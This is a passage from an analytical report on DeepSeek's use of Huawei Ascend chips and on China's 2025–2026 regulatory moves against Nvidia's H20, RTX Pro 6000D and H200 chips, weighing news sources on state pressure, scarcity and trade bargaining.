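On 5 June 2026 the Shenzhen city government announced that a team including Huawei had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training refines a pre-trained model for particular tasks. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) lists Huawei's partners as two Shenzhen research institutes and a campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, but not DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published V4's weights, so the team didn't need its help, and the project provides little evidence about DeepSeek's own choice of chips.

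Tom's Hardware objected that the announcement gave no benchmarks, running time or measure of how efficiently the team had used the chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper released a month later by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, one of the partners, seems to describe the same project and gives some of these figures. With the publicly available recipe, the chips used 11.67% of their theoretical speed for useful calculation. The team raised this to 34.22% on the same hardware by reorganising the work and rewriting key programs.

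Those numbers are the best public measurements of the faults that the Financial Times' insiders described. In the team's profile of the training, communication took up 52.2% of the chips' working time. Traffic between experts, which *DeepSeek-V4* treats as a bottleneck, accounted for only 7.6%, which the team attributes to the fast links in Huawei's 384-chip system. Most of the rest came from how the team divided the model among the chips. V4's unusual attention mechanism took about a quarter of the calculation time, during which the chips' arithmetic units were mostly idle. Much of the slowness therefore came from poor software, which engineers can fix faster than they can redesign a chip.

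The job was also far smaller than the one DeepSeek had reportedly failed at. The institute specialised V4 for problems such as scheduling and transport planning, and the last training stage used 10,000 examples, whereas DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. The project makes it more plausible that Ascend chips could one day handle pre-training, but doesn't show that they can yet.

### A large order and closer cooperation

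In September 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) summarises the report, and Сизов (2026), in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, translates it into Ukrainian in more detail. DeepSeek wanted the chips to run its models. One source said it had no current plans to train models on them, although Huawei had designed and promoted the 950DT for training. Bloomberg also reported that DeepSeek had tried to train earlier models on Huawei's chips but had so far relied on Nvidia's for training. The report supports the Financial Times's account of the failed attempt, but not its account of official encouragement.

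The sources said DeepSeek would have bought even more of Huawei's best chips, but Huawei could not make enough. Shortages of parts such as high-end memory would limit production of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands in 2026, and DeepSeek's share could take more than a year to deliver.

The next step is better documented because DeepSeek announced it. *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ChinaTechNews, describes a 30 September WeChat post in which DeepSeek said it was publishing programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, including libraries for calculation and communication between chips. The two companies had also worked on a system of 128 linked Ascend 950 chips. DeepSeek recommended TileLang, an open-source language for programming AI chips, as simpler than CUDA. It had already used TileLang for V4.

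These tools address a weakness that persisted in 2026 even for inference. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, notes that the Ascend version of vLLM is a separate codebase that replaces large parts of the original. It supports only some of the features available on Nvidia's chips, and these vary by version. Huawei said in September that it expected wide use of its systems for training in 2027, which suggests such use was still limited.

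In October, two unnamed people told The Information that DeepSeek was helping shape the design of Huawei's future chips. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* says the collaboration could help China build leading models without Nvidia's technology. *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026) describes the relationship as reportedly closer than is usual between a supplier and a customer. If this is accurate, DeepSeek's influence on Chinese hardware went well beyond choosing a number format to suit it.

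### State pressure, scarcity and commercial choice

The Financial Times report is the most direct evidence of a link between DeepSeek's success and official pressure over chips. It dates the encouragement to after R1's release, and R1 is the obvious reason for officials to have taken an interest in the company's hardware. But the report concerns only one company, and regulators had been steering others toward Huawei and Cambricon since 2024. They may have extended the same advice to DeepSeek once it became important. In that case, R1 would have made DeepSeek a target of the policy without necessarily making the policy tougher for other companies.

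The failure of the R2 run also casts some doubt on the idea that DeepSeek gave Beijing confidence in Chinese chips. If officials knew about the failure, they knew by the summer that DeepSeek could not train on Ascend even with Huawei's engineers on site. But they may not have seen this as a reason to spare the H20, because that chip is mainly useful for inference, and DeepSeek was still using Ascend for that.

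A shortage of computing power is the best-supported explanation for DeepSeek's cooperation with Huawei in 2026. According to CBINEWS, DeepSeek said that a lack of high-end computing power was limiting its V4-Pro service, and that it expected to cut the price sharply once Ascend 950 systems arrived in quantity. A company in that position would buy from Huawei without prompting. Commercial interest can also explain the joint design work, since a customer planning to buy 160,000 chips has good reason to want the next ones to suit its models.

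DeepSeek's continued use of Nvidia chips for training is evidence against heavy state pressure. A company under strict orders would presumably have moved at least some of its main training to Huawei's Ascend chips and accepted worse results. DeepSeek seems instead to have chosen the better chip for each job, which officials were reportedly willing to tolerate in 2024. The WeChat post calls for "independent, self-controlled" software, which is close to the Communist Party's stock phrase, but a Chinese company might use such language whatever its reasons for working with Huawei.

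Scarcity and state pressure are hard to separate because both governments helped create the shortage. The US barred Nvidia's best chips from China, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the weaker ones the US still allowed. DeepSeek may therefore have turned to Huawei partly because of Beijing's policy, even if no official pressed it to do so in 2026.

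## China's official acts and reported guidance against Nvidia

Regulators' pressure in the summer of 2025 extended beyond DeepSeek. China's internet and data regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia on 31 July, and in September the competition regulator found that the company had broken antitrust law. Both agencies announced these steps publicly. They did not publish the instructions that officials sent to Chinese companies about Nvidia's chips, and the only accounts come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Official statements can give a pretext, and leaks may come closer to the real reason, but some of the most important leaks here come from a single person.

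### The summons over the H20

The CAC told Nvidia to explain "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting documents, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). A backdoor is a hidden means of getting into a device or controlling it. The CAC said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. It did not name the experts or say that anyone had found such a function in an H20.

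Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would allow remote access or control. The American proposals were real, however. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, describes the Chip Security Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House of Representatives in May. It would require advanced chips to include mechanisms for detecting smuggling, but it had not advanced since. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, also recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips. These proposals gave Chinese officials a reason to worry about future Nvidia chips, but they are not evidence of backdoors in the H20s already on sale.

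The CAC cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. All three allow regulators to summon a company when they find a significant risk, and a summons is not normally a penalty. Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is trivial for Nvidia. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023 and failed the company seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of them.

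Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat that some foreign chips and devices might contain backdoors. It suggested that people in sensitive posts could use Chinese chips and operating systems instead. Doing so would serve both security and self-reliance, so it is hard to tell from this advice alone which goal officials cared about more.

### The antitrust finding

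On 15 September the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's competition regulator, announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the antimonopoly law. The case concerns Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment that Nvidia bought for $6.9 billion in 2020. SAMR had approved the purchase on conditions meant to protect competition, and it said Nvidia had not met them. SAMR planned to investigate further before deciding on penalties, according to JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025).

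SAMR opened the case in December 2024, before R1's release, so DeepSeek's success in January cannot explain why it began. Briefly's *China rules that Nvidia violated its antitrust laws* dates the opening to a week after the US tightened its controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, which suggests retaliation.

The timing of the announcement suggests bargaining. China and the US were holding trade talks that week (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*). Duong (2025), in *China accuses NVIDIA of violating anti-monopoly laws*, relays a report that SAMR had reached its conclusion several weeks earlier and held it back, which would mean the timing was deliberate.

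### Reported notices to companies about the H20

Bloomberg's report of 12 August, based on interviews with more than half a dozen people, is the best-sourced account of the private guidance. Those people said authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks, discouraging use of the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies, but it was not a ban. Advisor Perspectives carries the full text of the report.

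In some of the letters, officials asked companies why they bought H20s instead of Chinese chips, whether they needed to, and whether they had found any security problems in the H20s, according to one of the people. The last question suggests officials were still looking for evidence of the flaws they had raised with Nvidia. Another person said officials had begun to discuss extending the stricter guidance to more uses.

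Also in August, the Financial Times reported something closer to an order. According to Engadget's summary, *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, the CAC told the biggest technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop placing new H20 orders until the government had finished a national security review. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. Notebookcheck dates the CAC's instruction to within a week of 15 July, so it probably came before the summons.

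The two newspapers' accounts are compatible if officials gave the largest buyers firmer instructions than other buyers. Alternatively, some recipients may have taken the same notices as advice and others as an order. Window guidance has no published text that could show which happened.

### The order against the RTX Pro 6000D

In mid-September the CAC went further and told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, according to three people cited by Wu, Leng and Bradshaw (2025) in the Financial Times report *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips*. Nvidia had introduced the chip for China in July, and several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands. After the regulator's instruction, these companies told their suppliers to stop work.

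Some early coverage described a ban on all of Nvidia's AI chips. The Financial Times later removed the word "all" from its story, and Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) carries a matching correction. Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that Bloomberg's own sources confirmed the order against the RTX Pro 6000D later that day. Two news organisations therefore support the claim that the CAC stopped purchases of one model, but there is much less evidence for a ban on all of Nvidia's AI chips.

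The clearest sign that the pressure had grown is that companies cancelled their orders, whereas in 2024 some buyers ignored the guidance and rushed to stock up on H20s. The companies gave up fairly little by obeying this time, though. Chinese engineers found the RTX Pro 6000D unimpressive in early tests, according to ChannelNews' *Nvidia’s Compliant Chip Blacklisted in Technology Sovereignty Push*, and could easily get older Nvidia products that were still useful.

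### The order of events

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Bloomberg reports guidance against the H20 | Unnamed sources |
| December 2024 | SAMR opens its antitrust case against Nvidia | Public |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Public |
| April 2025 | The US blocks H20 sales to China | Public |
| 14 July 2025 | The US lifts the block | Public |
| 15 July 2025 | US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick speaks about the H20 on television | Public |
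| By about 22 July 2025 | The CAC tells large companies to halt new H20 orders | Unnamed sources |
| 31 July 2025 | The CAC summons Nvidia | Public |
| 12 August 2025 | Bloomberg reports notices sent over the previous few weeks | Unnamed sources |
| 14 August 2025 | The Financial Times reports that DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Huawei's chips | Unnamed sources |
| 21 August 2025 | DeepSeek releases V3.1 | Public |
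| 15 September 2025 | SAMR announces its antitrust finding | Public |
| 17 September 2025 | The Financial Times reports the order against the RTX Pro 6000D | Unnamed sources |

DeepSeek released V3.1 too late for it to have influenced the summons or the first notices. It could have influenced the September order, which came about four weeks later, but Beijing's pressure on Nvidia was already rising by then.

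The CAC reportedly acted six months after R1 and within about a week of the American reversal, so the reversal was the likely trigger. R1 could still have mattered as a background condition, since the US block accounts for about half of that six-month gap. DeepSeek's success would then help explain how hard the CAC pushed in July, but not the timing.

### Security fears and trade bargaining

The CAC stated only one motive for the summons, concern about tracking and remote shutdown. That concern fits the guidance Bloomberg described, which was strictest for government work. China had previously placed similar restrictions on Tesla cars and iPhones at some sensitive sites. The concern is also reasonable, because a government that depends on a rival's chips would want to know whether the rival can switch them off.

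Concern about a backdoor does not explain the letters' other questions, which covered a company's need for the H20 and its reasons for not choosing a Chinese chip. Those questions make sense if officials also wanted to move business to Chinese suppliers. Bloomberg's sources described both aims.

Trade bargaining explains the antitrust finding much better than it explains the guidance. The summons came days after US–China trade talks in Stockholm, as Chen (2025) points out in *For Nvidia*, but secret notices are an odd way to pressure Washington unless officials expected them to leak. Beijing also does not appear to have wanted the H20 as a concession. Lutnick and other American officials said they had released the chip as part of a deal for Chinese rare-earth minerals, while China's Ministry of Commerce denied that it had asked for the H20. Discouraging purchases made the American concession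 worth less, which might have helped China ask for something better, but no insider in these reports gives that as the reason.

### Lutnick's remarks

One explanation is that Lutnick's remarks provoked the crackdown. On 15 July, a day after the US lifted its block, he told CNBC that the US was selling China only its fourth-best chip. He wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found the remarks "insulting", and that the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry then looked for ways to keep companies from buying H20s.

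The remarks and the reversal were only a day apart, so the dates can't show which of them officials were reacting to. A source close to the regulators said, in a quotation carried by Fudzilla, that Lutnick's speech gave officials "one more reason to intensify" their efforts. That implies they already had other reasons, and the 2024 guidance against the same chip confirms it.

Besides being insulting, Lutnick's remarks gave a strong argument to officials who wanted companies to drop Nvidia. Party leaders had warned for years about dependence on foreign technology, and now a member of the American cabinet had said on television that dependence was the goal. The remarks probably made the guidance come sooner and in firmer language, but officials would have had little reason to respond by steering orders to Huawei unless they were already interested in replacing Nvidia.

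### Official confidence in Chinese chips

Wu and colleagues report a different kind of reason, which is that regulators had concluded Chinese AI chips were as good as the ones Nvidia could sell in China, or better. The regulators had recently called in Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, which all design AI chips, to make the comparison. This account comes from one person, though an industry insider separately described a "top-level consensus" that domestic supply would be enough. The newspaper had also reported that Chinese chip makers aimed to triple the country's output of AI processors in 2026.

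The American block may have contributed to this judgement. Fudzilla, summarising the Financial Times's August report, says that companies tested more Huawei and Cambricon chips after the US cut off the H20 in April. By July, regulators would have had results from real use that they lacked in 2024, when they reportedly held back for fear of handicapping Chinese AI companies. This would explain why they were less cautious the second time, even if DeepSeek had no influence.

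There are good reasons to doubt the judgement. The regulators had asked the makers about their own products, and the comparison was with chips Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American rules. A chip that matches an H20 in speed may also still have the software and stability problems that Huawei's customers kept running into. Wu and colleagues say only that the meetings were recent, so the meetings may have taken place after the July guidance. If so, they could help explain the RTX Pro 6000D order but not the first notices.

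Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Bloomberg he thought Beijing was using regulatory uncertainty to create a captive market just large enough to absorb what Huawei could make, while letting companies buy H20s to meet the rest of their needs. This explanation doesn't require officials to have believed that Chinese chips were good enough. It fits the August notices well, because a government convinced that its own chips could replace the H20 would have had less reason to stop short of a ban. The September order is more consistent with confidence in Chinese chips, but officials risked little by blocking the RTX Pro 6000D because few engineers wanted it.

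### DeepSeek as a motive

The CAC's notice does not mention DeepSeek. Nor do Bloomberg's August report and the Financial Times's September report, although both discuss Beijing's reasons for turning companies away from Nvidia. The insiders in these accounts talk about security, Lutnick, and the quality and supply of Chinese chips. The antitrust case concerns a merger from 2020. The Financial Times's report on R2 comes closest to explicitly linking DeepSeek to Beijing's campaign, but it concerns pressure on DeepSeek itself, not on other companies.

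This silence is only moderate evidence against the DeepSeek explanation. An official might feel confident without citing that confidence to a reporter, and the Carnegie researchers' argument that R1 restored the leadership's confidence could be correct even if nobody mentioned R1 in a meeting about the H20. But the same insiders were willing to attribute policy to something as awkward as wounded pride. If DeepSeek had figured prominently in the regulators' discussions, someone would probably have said so.

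The existing evidence of Beijing's confidence is about hardware. Regulators asked chip makers how their processors performed. ChannelNews describes state television footage of Premier Li Qiang at a data centre, where slides compared Chinese chips favourably with the H20. R1 was of little use in such a comparison, since DeepSeek built it on Nvidia's chips.

### Resistance from Chinese buyers

Chinese companies had practical reasons to object. Biden administration officials estimated that losing the H20 would make running advanced models three to six times as expensive for them. Bloomberg found that analysts broadly agreed companies still wanted the chip, and TechRadar describes the large technology companies as reluctant to give up Nvidia for weaker hardware. An executive at one of them told the Financial Times in September that people had earlier hoped Nvidia's supplies would resume, but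 it was now "all hands on deck to build the domestic system".

That remark suggests the companies were obeying more than agreeing, and their later orders suggest that their preferences had hardly changed. In October 2026, BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with American rules. Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. Companies may order more than they need when they expect a shortage, so three million probably overstates real demand. Even so, the orders indicate that the companies did not consider Chinese chips an adequate replacement.

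### The H200 in 2026

The H200 was a harder test of Beijing's policy because it is much stronger than the H20 and Chinese makers had yet to match it. After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and the US eased its licensing policy in January 2026. Washington then approved ten buyers, but Beijing restricted purchases. In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

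Beijing relented slightly that month. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) describes a plan to let selected companies buy limited numbers of Nvidia chips if they explained why a Chinese chip would not do. DeepSeek was reportedly one of them. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the approvals were for training and might total fewer than 200,000 chips, while officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. This division closely matches the strengths of Chinese hardware. Officials would have had less reason to ask each buyer whether a Chinese chip could do the job if backdoors had been their main concern. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries followed in August, but that most of the chips each company could buy under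 its American licence had to stay outside the mainland.

Two people told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The first figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, but Reuters' figures for servers imply a price of roughly $35,000 per chip a year earlier. Either the stockpile is much smaller than reported or Nvidia records many of those sales under other countries. Kress also said, without explaining why, that Nvidia had stopped shipping these products to China and had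 no current plans to resume.
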